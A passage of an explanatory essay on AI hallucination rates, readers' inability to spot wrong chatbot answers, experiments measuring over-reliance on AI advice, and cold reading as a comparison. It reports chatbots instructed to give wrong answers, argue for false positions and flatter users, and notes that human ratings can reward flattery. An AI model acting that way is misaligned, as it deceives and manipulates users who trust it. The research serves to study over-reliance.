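$$\text{rate}=\frac{\text{wrong}}{\text{wrong}+\text{partly right}+\text{not attempted}}$$

In autumn 2026 the rate was 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 11% for its Gemini 4 Carbon. The firm's October article on Gemini 4 Carbon reported a rate of 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reported 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, although only one model was more accurate.

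A rate of 59% doesn't mean that 59% of the model's answers are false. Right answers aren't in the formula at all, so the rate describes only what happens when the model fails to give one. The firm also publishes a net score, in which wrong answers count against right ones, and this makes it possible to work out roughly what two of the models did on every 100 questions:

| | Claude Fable 5.1 | Gemini 4 Carbon |
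|---|---|---|
| Right | 68 | 59 |
| Wrong | 22 | 5 |
| Declined or partly right | 10 | 36 |
| Hallucination rate | 69% | 11% |
| Chance that a definite answer is right | 76% | 93% |

Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy that Artificial Analysis lists on the page, so it would win if answers were marked only right or wrong. Gemini 4 Carbon wins by 54 to 46 on the net score, which subtracts one point for each wrong answer. If each wrong answer lost nine points, Claude would finish far below zero and Gemini would still finish above it. Which model is better therefore depends on how much harm a mistake would do to the user. Someone looking for leads to check might prefer Claude because it gets more answers right, but someone who can't check anything should probably prefer Gemini because it declines to answer more often.

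These rates don't carry over directly to everyday use. The test, introduced in *AA-Omniscience* (2025), measures recall of facts without search tools, whereas many chatbots can look things up. The questions are also hard, and when the firm revised the test in October, it removed those that had become too easy. A model may also give a wrong answer without guessing, because it learned a false statement from its training text and assigns it a high probability.

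Companies' own figures can be harder to interpret. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it announced a hallucination rate of 4.2%, then changed the figure to 2% about three hours later. Fortune (2026) found the change in archived copies of the announcement and quotes OpenAI as saying it had made fixes so that the numbers would reflect its best estimate of the model's performance. Readers cannot compare either figure with the AA-Omniscience rates without knowing which questions OpenAI asked and what denominator it used.

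Developers do seem able to reduce guessing. When the test first appeared, Artificial Analysis (2025) found that all but three models were more likely to answer a difficult question wrongly than correctly. Google then cut its guessing rate by 38 percentage points between Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro, according to The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*. Some of the incentives have changed too, because guessing now lowers a model's score in Artificial Analysis' overall ranking. Accuracy on the 3,000 AA-Omniscience questions counts for 10% of that score and not guessing for another 5%, according to the firm's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*.

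### Why polish looks like knowledge

Users would most like to know what the table's last row describes, but the wording of an answer doesn't reveal it. They do notice how easily the answer reads. Psychologists call this ease processing fluency, and they have found that people tend to judge a statement as truer when it is easier to take in, even if the ease comes from something irrelevant such as a clearer typeface. Conversely, in experiments that Daniel Oppenheimer published in 2006, readers thought a writer less intelligent when the text used needlessly long words.

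In people, fluency is fairly good evidence of competence because it is hard to produce without knowing the subject. Someone who can explain the tax treatment of a second home in four clear paragraphs has usually had to learn about it, while someone who hasn't will hesitate, contradict himself or get the terms wrong. Fluency isn't proof, though, and an actor with almost nothing to say once charmed an audience of experts.

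A language model can easily write polished prose, even without the facts. Grammar, tone and the layout of an expert's answer follow patterns that a model learns well, but a particular date or court case may follow no pattern, so a model can get a birthday wrong in a well-written sentence. Polished text is also cheap. *Developing an LLM-Based Feedback System Grounded in Evidence-Centered Design* (Maus, Kieser and colleagues, 2025) reports a cost of about 0.7 US cents for two rounds of individual feedback on a student's physics solution, the price of 1.8 seconds of a human tutor's time at $14 an hour.

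Readers who believe a chatbot because it writes clearly are applying a rule that works fairly well on people but badly on chatbots. Clear text is a poor reason to believe a chatbot, because the model would have written clearly whether or not the answer was right. The rule still has some use, since garbled text is a good reason for doubt.

### What readers can tell from an answer

Steyvers and colleagues measured how much readers learn from a model's wording, in experiments with 301 people in the United States. Each person saw 40 questions, each with a model's answer and explanation, and estimated the probability that the answer was right. GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects, and a small version of GPT-4o answered trivia questions. The researchers also recorded each model's internal confidence, which for multiple-choice questions was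 the probability the model assigned to its chosen option. For trivia, they showed the model its own answer, asked whether it was true, and recorded the probability it assigned to "true".

In the first experiment, 122 people read the explanations that the models produced by default. AUC, as before, is the chance that a right answer got more confidence than a wrong one:

| Model | AUC of the model's internal confidence | AUC of readers' confidence |
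|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM 2 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o (small version) | 0.78 | 0.59 |

The gap was about as wide for the other two models as for GPT-3.5. People who rated their own knowledge of a subject above 50% did not do better by a statistically significant margin.

Readers were also overconfident. For GPT-3.5, the average gap between their confidence and the model's accuracy was about 29 percentage points. That figure probably exaggerates the problem in ordinary use, because the researchers chose questions across the whole range of the models' confidence, and the models were right only 50% to 63% of the time. A reader who expected a chatbot's usual accuracy would have looked overconfident on these questions even if that expectation was reasonable elsewhere. The choice of questions explains the low AUC less well, since the models' own probabilities did much better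 on the same questions.

The second experiment, with another 179 people, varied the explanations. The researchers told the models to say they were sure, somewhat sure or not sure of an answer, and to give a long explanation, a short one or none. Readers' confidence fell clearly with each step down in stated certainty. They also trusted longer explanations more. For GPT-3.5, the long ones had a median of 115 words and the short ones 34. But the extra length didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. The average AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with only a statement of certainty.

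Longer answers are likely more convincing because readers treat length as a sign that there are good reasons, without weighing them. Processing fluency probably doesn't explain the effect, since 115 words take more effort to read than 34. Steyvers and colleagues cite a 1984 paper by Richard Petty and John Cacioppo, who found that the number of arguments swayed students with little at stake, while students who expected the issue to affect them paid more attention to quality. People who are paid about $12 an hour to judge trivia answers have little at stake. A patient may read about her own diagnosis more carefully, though she may not be able to judge the reasons any better.

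The researchers simulated informative wording by keeping only the judgments in which the wording happened to match the model's internal confidence, with "not sure" when the probability was low and "sure" when it was high. In these cases, readers' confidence was closer to the model's accuracy, and they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Displaying uncertainty is therefore a promising remedy, but nobody in the study used a chatbot whose wording was consistently informative. The readers' own answers to the multiple-choice questions didn't improve, because they still didn't know better ones.

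Steyvers and colleagues offer two guesses about why models don't already match their wording to their confidence, though the experiments don't test either. The first is that during post-training, people often choose between possible answers, and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer. If they prefer long, detailed answers, it will learn to write those whether or not it has good grounds. The second is that once a model has written "The answer is C", the most likely continuation is an argument for C, so the explanation sounds more assertive than the probabilities behind the choice justify.

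All three models are old. Newer ones are right much more often, which by itself should reduce overconfidence, since a reader who expects 90% accuracy may now get it. But higher accuracy wouldn't help readers find the remaining errors, which may be subtler. These AUC figures are therefore better evidence that readers can fail to tell from the wording whether an answer is right than of how well people judge the chatbots of late 2026.

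### When the answer comes with reasons

The physics feedback that cost 0.7 cents is a small example of readers missing errors. Maus and colleagues offered it as practice to entrants in the German Physics Olympiad, a competition for secondary school students. GPT-4o commented on each student's solution, using the researchers' outline of the correct approach. Thirty-eight students gave 64 ratings of how factually correct the feedback seemed, with an average of 4.4 on a scale from 1 to 5. Two people checked the feedback and found at least one error in 13 of the 64 cases, but only two students had mentioned an error in their comments.

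The researchers compared ratings of correct and faulty feedback on the one problem that enough students had attempted. The 27 students who got correct feedback rated it 4.3 out of 5 on average, and the 9 who got faulty feedback rated it 4.0. The difference wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.28), but with nine people in one group, the study could easily have missed a real difference. Some of the errors were also minor slips in calculation, and a student might fairly give a 4 to feedback that was sound apart from one number. Maus and colleagues suggest that the expert-like language hid the errors. That is plausible, but every student got polished feedback, so the study can't separate the effect of the polish from the difficulty of the physics. One student did catch a serious mistake and rated the feedback 1. The system had rejected a correct solution because its axes pointed in an unusual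 direction.

A larger experiment tested whether explanations change what people do. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) had 320 people make 20 judgments each. Half predicted from a short profile whether a student would pass a course, and the other half whether a person earned more than a certain amount. Everyone saw GPT-4o's prediction, which was right roughly 70% of the time. Three quarters of the participants also saw an explanation in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style, which appeared word by word, as in a chatbot. After each judgment, participants learned whether they had been right.

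The explanations made no significant difference to accuracy (p = 0.44), but they did affect how often people followed the AI's prediction. Only the neutral explanations increased this significantly compared with the prediction alone. The extremely persuasive style had less effect, perhaps because people noticed the attempt to persuade them. Explanations raised reliance on wrong predictions as well as right ones, and in some cases raised it more for the wrong ones. The researchers hadn't planned to compare right and wrong predictions, so this is weaker evidence than the main results.

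If the AI is right 70% of the time and an explanation makes people follow every prediction 5 percentage points more often, they gain 3.5 points on the right predictions and lose 1.5 on the wrong ones, so their accuracy should rise by 2 points. For accuracy to stay the same, the increase has to be more than twice as large on the wrong predictions. The experiment might have been unable to detect a gain as small as 2 points, so it doesn't establish that explanations cancel out their own benefit. But it showed no sign of the benefit people usually expect from reasons, which is that people agree when the reasons are good and notice a mistake when they are bad.

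GPT-4o was no longer the newest model when data collection ended. Marusich and colleagues ran the same prompts on later models, compared the predictions and the texts, and saw little reason to expect a different result, though they didn't repeat the experiment with people. The participants had an advantage over most chatbot users because they learned within seconds whether each decision had been right.

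## How often people follow wrong AI answers

Someone who can't tell whether a chatbot's answer is right can accept it, look the matter up, work it out themselves, or leave the question open. In 2026, four research groups published studies in which they made a chatbot give wrong answers and recorded what people did with them.

### Puzzles with a tempting wrong answer

*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) used seven reasoning puzzles that each tend to lead people to a particular mistake. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, the bat costs $1 more than the ball, and people have to work out the price of the ball. The answer is 5 cents. Most people first think it is 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20.

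Participants could open a chat with GPT-4o beside each puzzle, ask it anything, and then give any answer they liked. Hidden instructions made it give the right answer to some puzzles, chosen at random, and the tempting wrong answer to the others, with a short justification each time. In the first study, 121 people worked without a chatbot and 238 had access to one. Those with access opened the chat on slightly more than half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed right answers 92.7% of the time and wrong answers 79.8% of the time.

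The paper also reports that people accepted 73.2% of wrong answers across all three studies, including conditions in which they had a time limit or earned money for right answers. The 80% figure comes from the first study alone. Both figures count only puzzles on which the chatbot was wrong and the person had opened the chat. People opened the chat on about 53% of the puzzles where it would have misled them, so they accepted its wrong answer on about 42% of all the puzzles where it would have misled them.

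People often reach the chatbot's wrong answers by themselves, so neither figure measures how many mistakes it caused. Participants got 45.8% of the puzzles right without a chatbot and 31.5% right with a wrong chatbot available, a loss of 14.3 points. They opened the chat on 52.8% of the puzzles. If the loss came entirely from those puzzles, they gave about 27 fewer right answers for every 100 times they consulted a wrong chatbot (14.3 ÷ 0.528). In most of the other cases where they "followed" it, they would probably have been wrong anyway.

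A right chatbot raised scores to 71.0%. Since the chatbot was right about half the time, people who had it scored about 51% overall, which is better than the people who had to think for themselves. The same thing happened in nearly every condition of the later studies, which had 485 and 450 participants:

| Condition | Right without the chatbot | Right with a chatbot that was wrong about half the time |
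|---|---|---|
| Study 1 | 46% | 51% |
| Study 2, no time limit | 47% | 52% |
| Study 2, 30 seconds per puzzle | 33% | 39% |
| Study 3, no payment or feedback | 42% | 50% |
| Study 3, payment and feedback | 64% | 63% |

In the later studies, each person attempted only one puzzle without the chatbot, so the figures for unaided performance are less precise. Still, these participants gained slightly from an AI that was no more accurate than a coin toss, because their own answers were slightly less accurate than that.

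The time limit lowered scores but didn't reliably change how often people followed wrong answers, which was 75% without the limit and 72% with it. It did make people's accuracy depend heavily on the chatbot's. Among people with the time limit who opened the chat at least twice, 71% of answers were right when the chatbot was right, and 12% were right when it was wrong.

Payment and feedback helped more. Half of the participants in the third study earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each question they answered correctly, and learned immediately whether they had been right. They followed 58% of the wrong AI answers they saw, compared with 80% in the other group. They also followed right answers slightly more often, so they were better at telling right from wrong answers, not just more suspicious. Everyone in this group got both payment and feedback, so the study can't show which of them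 made the difference.

Access to the chatbot also made people more confident. In the first study, their average confidence was 77%, compared with 65% for people without it. Their better scores justified only about 5 points of that 12-point difference. People who happened to receive more wrong answers weren't significantly less confident than those who received fewer.

In the three studies combined, people resisted wrong answers better if they did well on a short reasoning test or said they enjoy effortful thinking, a trait psychologists call need for cognition. People who said they trusted AI resisted less. They answered the trust questions after finishing the puzzles, though, so relying on the chatbot may have increased their trust instead of resulting from it.

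Shaw and Nave call their finding "cognitive surrender", which means adopting an AI's answer with little or no thought of one's own. They contrast it with cognitive offloading, such as using a calculator for one step of a problem and reasoning through the rest oneself. But they recorded only the participants' answers. Their analysis counts every wrong answer adopted from the chat as surrender, even if the participant had worked out "10 cents" herself before seeing the same answer from the chatbot. The term probably fits many participants, but the 73% and 80% figures are too high as estimates of how often people stopped thinking.

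### Questions that people would otherwise leave open

Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, studied whether people choose to answer a question at all. In five experiments with 3,132 participants, they asked six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the animated film *Momo*. Participants could always decline to answer. The researchers expected to find little online text about such details, and the model they used, Step 3.5 Flash, got nearly all of the questions wrong.

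The largest difference was in the second experiment, where people without the AI left 44% of the questions open and people who could consult it left 3% open. In the other experiments, when no money was at stake, the share left open ranged from 17% to 36% without the AI and from 1% to 6% with it. The 17% comes from an experiment that asked people how confident they were after every question, which may have encouraged them to guess.

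People gave more answers when they had the AI, but they didn't get more right. In the conditions without money at stake, they got 27.5% of the questions right on their own and 9.2% with the AI. Some people must therefore have used the AI's answer in place of one that they knew or would have guessed correctly.

Only one of the experiments measured confidence. People without the AI were on average 30% confident and were right 28% of the time, so overall their confidence closely matched their accuracy. People with the AI were on average 76% confident and were right 10% of the time.

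Most participants could choose whether to ask the AI, but in the last experiment its answer appeared automatically beside every question, like the summary above search results. The effect was about as large as when participants had a choice. People left 1% of the questions unanswered instead of 35%, and got 7% right instead of 27%.

Some participants gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining, so answering was worthwhile only if they were more likely to be right than wrong. When the researchers repeated this rule before every question, people with the AI asked for its advice 4.5 times out of six instead of 5.3. They got 16% of the questions right instead of 11%, and declined 8% instead of 2%, which was still far too few. People without the AI were right on 27% of the questions, wrong on 32% and declined the rest, so on average they would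 have lost about 3 cents over the six questions. People with the AI were wrong on 76% and would have lost about 36 cents.

The researchers chose these questions because they expected models to fail on them. In July 2026 they asked GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash the same six questions. All three failed on the hardest one, about the car a character drives in an Italian comedy, but often answered the others correctly. Someone who asked a leading chatbot about the turtle would therefore have been much more likely to get a right answer than the participants were.

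### Advisers with a good or bad record

People who use the same chatbot for months might learn how far to trust it. Jones and colleagues tested a short version of this in four experiments. Participants answered 30 questions, mostly about physics, probability and logic, each with two possible answers. They then discussed five of the questions with an adviser for up to five minutes each. In the first three experiments, the adviser was GPT-4.5, instructed to argue for a particular answer whether or not it was true. Its first four answers gave participants a track record to judge it by, and in the fifth conversation it always disagreed with the participant.

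The third experiment, with 420 students, was the hardest test for the adviser. The last question was the one that each student had answered correctly with the most confidence, 95% on average, and the adviser argued for the wrong answer. These are the shares of students it talked out of the right one:

| The adviser's first four answers | Students who learned the correct answer each time | Students who didn't |
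|---|---|---|
| All right | 67% | 38% |
| All wrong | 21% | 48% |

The difference between 38% and 48% isn't statistically significant. Without feedback, then, there is no sign that the adviser's record mattered at all.

All the students behind the 67% gave up a right answer, and the adviser's good record made its one false claim more persuasive. It would therefore be a mistake to read the 67% as well-earned trust and the 21% as healthy doubt. Still, the students had reason to trust the adviser. They had just seen it prove right four times, including twice when they had been confident and wrong. Confidence was a poor guide on these questions, since 45% of the answers that people gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong.

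The two earlier experiments ended with a question that the person was unsure about, and the adviser's answer to it was true about half the time. People followed that answer much more than half the time. Without feedback, 89% followed an adviser that had been wrong four times, and 90% followed one that had been right four times. With feedback, 61% still followed the adviser that had always been wrong, although the group rated its reliability at an average of 2.5 out of 7. Skitka's students in the flight simulator also followed most of the wrong directives from an aid, even though they underestimated its accuracy.

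People did notice some of the false claims. When the adviser contradicted them in the first four conversations of the third experiment, students without feedback accepted its answer 81% of the time if it was right and 48% of the time if it was wrong. They resisted some claims but didn't conclude that the adviser was unreliable, and they were no more careful with it on the last question.

The fourth experiment compared GPT-5 with human advisers. Participants agreed with the AI after 83% of conversations and with the human after 65%, including conversations in which the adviser had agreed with them from the start. When the adviser disagreed in the first conversation, the AI persuaded them 83% of the time and the human 50%. However, the human advisers were other participants with no special knowledge, and about half the time they had to argue against their own answer, so the result doesn't show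 that people prefer a chatbot to a doctor or a physics teacher.

The researchers also tagged the tactics in each conversation. Flattery was the tactic most strongly associated with success, even when they considered only the adviser's opening message and allowed for how the participant had started. They didn't assign flattery at random, so it may not have caused the success. It also isn't necessary, since GPT-5 was very persuasive despite flattering people in only 8% of comparable conversations, compared with 40% for GPT-4.5.

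As in the puzzle experiments, people who enjoyed effortful thinking were harder to mislead. People who rated themselves as more expert in a subject answered more questions on it correctly at the start, but they were no better at resisting the adviser.

GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 were instructed here to argue for false answers, whereas a chatbot that makes an ordinary mistake may back down when a user objects. Even with instructions to persuade, the AI advisers abandoned 8% of their false positions.

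### What heavy reliance looks like on a screen

Experiments like these find over-reliance by comparing answers afterwards. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, looked for signs of it while people were still working. They recorded the clicks, scrolling, typing and copying of 77 people who used a GPT-4 chatbot to rank items by their usefulness for survival on the moon or in a desert, summarise a science article, and plan a trip to Copenhagen. The chatbot's answers contained planted errors. For instance, its summary of the article had sneezing clearing out cells instead of particles. People who kept more of the errors in their final work scored higher for over-reliance.

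In the travel task, heavy reliers copied and pasted five or six times a minute, often a whole paragraph at a time, and rarely edited the result. Light reliers did so one to three times a minute and sometimes rewrote what they had pasted. Light reliers also tended to start the article and travel tasks by scrolling through the instructions, a pattern that never appeared in the groups with high over-reliance. In the ranking task, heavy reliers switched to the chatbot's answer and back for each item, while light reliers read the answer once and then did the ranking themselves.

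Some people who relied heavily on the chatbot hesitated and asked it a follow-up question, then accepted its answer. The researchers had instructed it to defend its errors, so the question only produced another plausible paragraph, even though asking a chatbot to justify itself can feel like checking.

A few of these patterns are based on fewer than ten people. The link between pasting and over-reliance is partly automatic, because pasting a whole paragraph also copies its errors. The researchers made the tasks hard enough that people would need the chatbot to finish in 15 minutes, which left less time for editing than an office worker might have. The careful start is more interesting, because reading the instructions doesn't by itself remove any errors. People who first form their own idea of the task may be able to notice when the chatbot's answer doesn't fit, or they may just be more careful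 in general.

### When it is sensible to follow a wrong answer

Whether it is sensible to delegate to an AI depends on what a person knows at the time. Participants in the study by Marcoccia and colleagues didn't know that the researchers had picked questions the AI would get wrong. The researchers therefore aren't quite right to argue that, because the AI was nearly always wrong, their results can't reflect sensible delegation to a reliable tool.

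Suppose a participant doesn't know what colour the turtle is and believes that chatbots get three quarters of film questions right. Under the payment rule, she should expect to earn 0.75 × 10 − 0.25 × 10 = 5 cents on average by copying the AI's answer and nothing by answering "I don't know", so she should copy it. It would also be reasonable for her to be about 75% confident in that answer, and to choose it over a vague memory of her own that she thinks is 30% likely to be right. She ends up wrong because she overestimated the AI's accuracy on this kind of question.

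Shaw and Nave accept this point and write that cognitive surrender "is not inherently irrational". Their results support it, since a participant who copied every answer would have scored about 50%, more than the average person managed alone. Unlike psychics, current chatbots have a good record on many tasks, so deferring to them is often the best thing a person can do. Anyone who defers to a good but imperfect source will sometimes accept a wrong answer.

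The planted errors also make the harm look larger than it would be with an accurate tool. If people accept 80% of wrong answers and the AI is wrong half the time, they accept 40 wrong answers for every 100 questions they ask. If the AI is wrong 5% of the time, they accept 4. People would probably accept a larger share of a more accurate tool's mistakes because they would have less reason to doubt it, but they could accept at most 5 per 100 questions. Shaw told PsyPost that the experiments are "a clean demonstration of the phenomenon rather than a complete map" of everyday use (Dolan, 2026, *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to "cognitive surrender," study finds*).

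Low stakes matter as well. A check is worth making when

$$e\times d\times L>c$$

where e is the chance that the answer is wrong, d is the chance that checking would find and fix the error, L is the loss from leaving it in, and c is the cost of the check in time or money. Take an AI that is wrong 5% of the time and a person whose checks fix 60% of the errors. If a mistake costs $1, a check is worth at most 3 cents of effort. If it means a $5,000 error on a tax return, a check is worth up to $150. A person who copies answers in a quiz might be much more careful with their taxes. None of these experiments can show whether people do adjust that much, because the most they offered for a right answer was 20 cents and a lottery entry.

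The version of the puzzle study with payment and feedback is the clearest case in these experiments of people relying on an AI more than they had reason to. The chatbot was wrong half the time, and participants could find that out as they went. Without the chatbot, people in that condition solved 64% of the puzzles, so by the formula a check was worth about 0.5 × 0.6 × 20 = 6 cents, or 18 seconds of work at $12 an hour. Checking an answer to the bat-and-ball puzzle takes one addition. Yet participants accepted most of the chatbot's wrong answers, though some may have needed more than a few puzzles to learn how bad it was.

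### Everyday use rarely corrects anyone

Relying on a tool is sensible delegation only if people know roughly how reliable it is, and that is harder to learn outside the laboratory. Jones and colleagues point out that the results of financial or dietary advice come late and have many causes, so a bad outcome doesn't clearly count against the chatbot. Questions about history or a quarrel with a friend may never get a definite answer. These users are in the same position as the students who received no feedback, who treated an adviser that was always wrong like one that was always right.

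The problem should be smaller where mistakes are easy to notice. A programmer quickly finds out if code doesn't run, and a traveller given the wrong opening hours finds out at the museum. But someone whose chatbot writes good code has still learned very little about whether its advice on drug interactions is reliable.

People have another reason to trust a chatbot that a company or public body offers under its own name. A customer who asks an airline's chatbot about refunds can reasonably assume that the airline stands behind the answer. In the Canadian case *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a tribunal held the airline responsible for its chatbot's misleading answer, even though the correct information was elsewhere on its website. The tribunal rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot was a separate entity.

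Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, found very little evidence that tested organization-backed chatbots directly. Most of the 18 studies they list come from related settings, such as AI search tools and medical questions. They distinguish between suspecting that an answer may be wrong, checking it, and acting on it, which researchers often treat as one thing. All 18 studies examined whether users acted on answers, but only six examined checking and two examined suspicion. A person who accepts a wrong answer may never have doubted it, may have doubted it but not checked, or may have checked and missed the error. The usual measure of over-reliance does not distinguish between these cases. No one yet knows whether people examine an official chatbot's answers less closely than ordinary search results.

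People can also get too little from a good AI. In one study in the review, members of the public used leading models to work out what was wrong in ten medical scenarios and what to do about it. They did worse than the models did alone, and no better than people who relied on their usual sources.

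## Cold reading, and the argument that chatbots work the same way

People who can't check an answer may judge it by how well it seems to fit them. Psychics exploit this with cold reading, in which they use general guesses and the client's own reactions to appear to have special knowledge of the client. In 2023 Baldur Bjarnason, a software engineer and web designer, argued that chatbots impress people in the same way, and that the chatbots' intelligence is an illusion in the user's mind. That claim is too strong, but there is good support for the weaker claim that a user's feeling that an answer is accurate is poor evidence that it is.

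### How a cold reading works

A psychic's audience is self-selected, since people who think psychics are frauds rarely pay for a reading. The psychologist Ray Hyman, who had worked as a palm reader, describes how a reading works in *Cold Reading* (1977). The reader begins by acting confident, claiming only modest powers, and telling the client that success depends on cooperation. The client is told to try to reinterpret any statement that seems slightly off so that it fits their own life. This gives the reader an excuse for mistakes and gets the client to do most of the interpreting.

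The reader then makes broad guesses about the client's problem. Most clients are worried about love, money or health, and their age, clothes and speech narrow the possibilities. The reader mentions a general kind of problem and watches the client's face and hands for a reaction, much as the horse Clever Hans watched his questioners when he seemed to do arithmetic. When a guess gets a reaction, the reader elaborates on it. Clients often then start explaining their situation, and the reader waits a while before telling them the same things in different words.

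Hyman retells a magician's story from the 1930s about a client who wore expensive jewellery, a wedding ring, a cheap black dress, and shoes of a brand advertised for people with foot trouble. The cold reader concluded that her husband had died recently and left her poor, and that she now had a job that kept her on her feet. He guessed that another man had proposed and that she felt guilty about remarrying so soon, so he told her to go ahead. According to the story, all his guesses were right.

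The Psi Encyclopedia's *Cold Reading* points out that clients tend to remember a reading's conclusions and forget the wrong guesses, which makes the reading seem more accurate in hindsight. Hyman once watched a tea-leaf reading in which the client talked for about three quarters of the time. Afterwards she insisted that she hadn't said a word, and praised the reader for knowing what she had told him.

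Readers also have stock techniques that make a miss unlikely. A Barnum statement, such as "You have a tendency to be critical of yourself", is true of most people, but each person takes it as specially true of themselves. The rainbow ruse, which the magician Ian Rowland describes in *Full Facts Book of Cold Reading*, credits the client with both a trait and its opposite, for example by saying that they are usually shy but can be the life of the party. The vanishing negative is a question such as "You don't like sports, do you?", which lets the reader claim to have been right whether or not the client likes sports.

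Shotgunning means making many guesses quickly and following up whichever one gets a response. A medium might tell a theatre audience that he is getting a name beginning with J, then an older man, then something about the chest. *Cold Reading*, an SMU course page, estimates that the television medium John Edward makes about one guess every two seconds. At that rate, 20 guesses take 40 seconds. If each guess has a 10% chance of fitting, the chance of at least one hit is 88% (1 − 0.9²⁰).

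### Forer's classroom experiment

In *The Fallacy of Personal Validation* (1949), Bertram Forer tested Barnum statements on the 39 students in his introductory psychology class. They filled in a form about their hobbies, reading and ambitions, and a week later each received a typed personality sketch with their name on it. All the sketches were identical. Forer had taken most of the 13 statements from a newsstand astrology book.

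The students gave the sketch an average of 4.26 out of 5 for how well it revealed their personality, and 16 of them gave it full marks. On average they accepted 10.2 of the 13 statements as true. All but one agreed that they tended to be critical of themselves, but only 12 agreed that some of their aspirations were pretty unrealistic. Forer then read the first statement aloud and asked who had something similar in their sketch. Every hand went up, and the class burst out laughing.

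The students may have been right about the statements, since most people probably are critical of themselves, but they were wrong to conclude that the form was a good personality test. All but one rated the test 4 or 5, and these ratings weren't significantly related to how many statements they had accepted. One student accepted only five statements and gave the sketch a 2, but still gave the test a 4.

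Psychologists now call this subjective validation, which means judging a statement accurate because one can connect it to oneself. It goes wrong because a hit is evidence of insight only if it would have been unlikely without insight:

$$\text{odds after the hit}=\text{odds before}\times\frac{P(\text{hit if the reader has real insight})}{P(\text{hit if the reader has none})}$$

Suppose a client puts the odds that a psychic has real powers at 1 to 1,000, and assumes that a real psychic would never miss. The statement about self-criticism fitted 38 of Forer's 39 students, so a hit multiplies the odds by 39/38, or about 1.03. Naming the client's birthday at the first attempt multiplies the odds by 365, which raises the chance to about 27%, assuming the psychic didn't look it up. A person who is equally impressed by both hits is ignoring how likely each one was without psychic powers.

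Hyman describes a 1955 study in which Norman Sundberg gave 44 students two personality sketches each. Experienced psychologists had written one from the student's answers to a standard personality test, and the other was a fake that would suit almost anyone. When asked which fitted better, 26 students chose the fake. Hyman takes this to mean that general statements are more persuasive than accurate ones. But if the students had guessed at random, a split at least this uneven would occur more than a quarter of the time, so it is safer to conclude that they couldn't tell which sketch was theirs. The test may also have been poor, leaving little for them to recognise.

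People can see through Barnum statements when they distrust the source. In the 1950s Hyman and his students gave Harvard students a sketch like Forer's, telling half that it came from an astrologer and the other half that it came from the "Harvard Basic Personality Profile". Both groups rated the individual statements equally true, but the astrology group rated the whole sketch lower and explained that such general statements would fit anyone. The students who believed in the test thought it described them in particular.

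Readers can fool themselves as well. Hyman took up palmistry as a teenager to earn money and didn't believe in it, but his clients kept confirming what he told them, and after a few years he was a firm believer. Then a friend, the mentalist Stanley Jaks, suggested telling a few clients the opposite of what their palms indicated. These readings were just as successful. Hyman adds in his *Manual for Cold Reading Workshop* (2012) that clients often confirmed even the quite specific claims found in palmistry books, such as that a break a third of the way along one line supposedly meant a serious head or brain condition at about the age of 30.

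So a seller can sincerely believe in a worthless product because the customers are happy. Hyman's story doesn't show how often this happens, which *The cold reading technique* (1988), a review of the subject, listed as a question for future research.

### The LLMentalist Effect

Bjarnason's essay "The LLMentalist Effect" (July 2023) matches the stages of a psychic's show to the stages of using a chatbot:

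| Stage | Psychic | Chatbot, according to Bjarnason |
|---|---|---|
| Audience | Mostly people open to the paranormal | Mostly people enthusiastic about AI |
| Scene | Dim lights, and a warning that the spirits may be hard to hear | Hype, and a warning that it is "early days" |
| First guess | A statement likely to fit somebody in the room | A likely continuation of the user's prompt |
| Reaction | The client responds, and the psychic follows up | The user responds, and the chatbot continues |
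| Result | The client remembers uncanny accuracy | The user is convinced that the chatbot thinks |

On this account, people who ask one question and leave are mostly safe from the illusion, which develops in long conversations where users keep finding ways to connect the replies to themselves. Bjarnason also objects to the word "hallucination", because it makes a false answer sound like a lapse in a mind that otherwise understands.

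Bjarnason doesn't think AI companies planned any of this. He blames reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method in which people rank a model's answers, a second model learns to predict the rankings, and developers train the chatbot to score well with the second model. He says most of the people doing the ranking are badly paid and lack the expertise and time to check facts, so they rank answers by tone and structure. Training on their choices then rewards statements that feel right. He suspects that this has taught chatbots to produce Barnum statements and the psychic's other tricks. The developers then saw how impressed people were and, like the young Hyman, believed in their own product.

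Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of language models, called the essay "Both damning and correct" in *LLMs aren't very bright. Why are so many people fooled?* He says the essay is from "last year", which dates his endorsement to 2024, so he was judging models about two years older than those of late 2026.

The point about human ratings is probably the most useful part of the essay. Steyvers and colleagues later made a similar guess about why chatbots write the long explanations that readers find convincing. Ratings can also reward a chatbot for agreeing with users and flattering them. But Bjarnason doesn't count the Barnum statements in chatbot answers or compare a model before and after training on human ratings. Raters also recognise some mistakes, so their choices should push a model towards accuracy as well as a pleasing tone. And developers now train models partly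 on mathematics and programming problems, where a computer can mark the answer.

### Likely answers can still be specific

Bjarnason's comparison depends on the idea that a chatbot's answers are "statistically generic", like a psychic's guesses. This confuses two kinds of likelihood. A Barnum statement is likely to be true of any client, whereas a chatbot's answer is likely given the particular text the user typed, so it can be very specific. "Paris" is a likely answer to a question about the capital of France but an unlikely one to a question about the capital of Japan.

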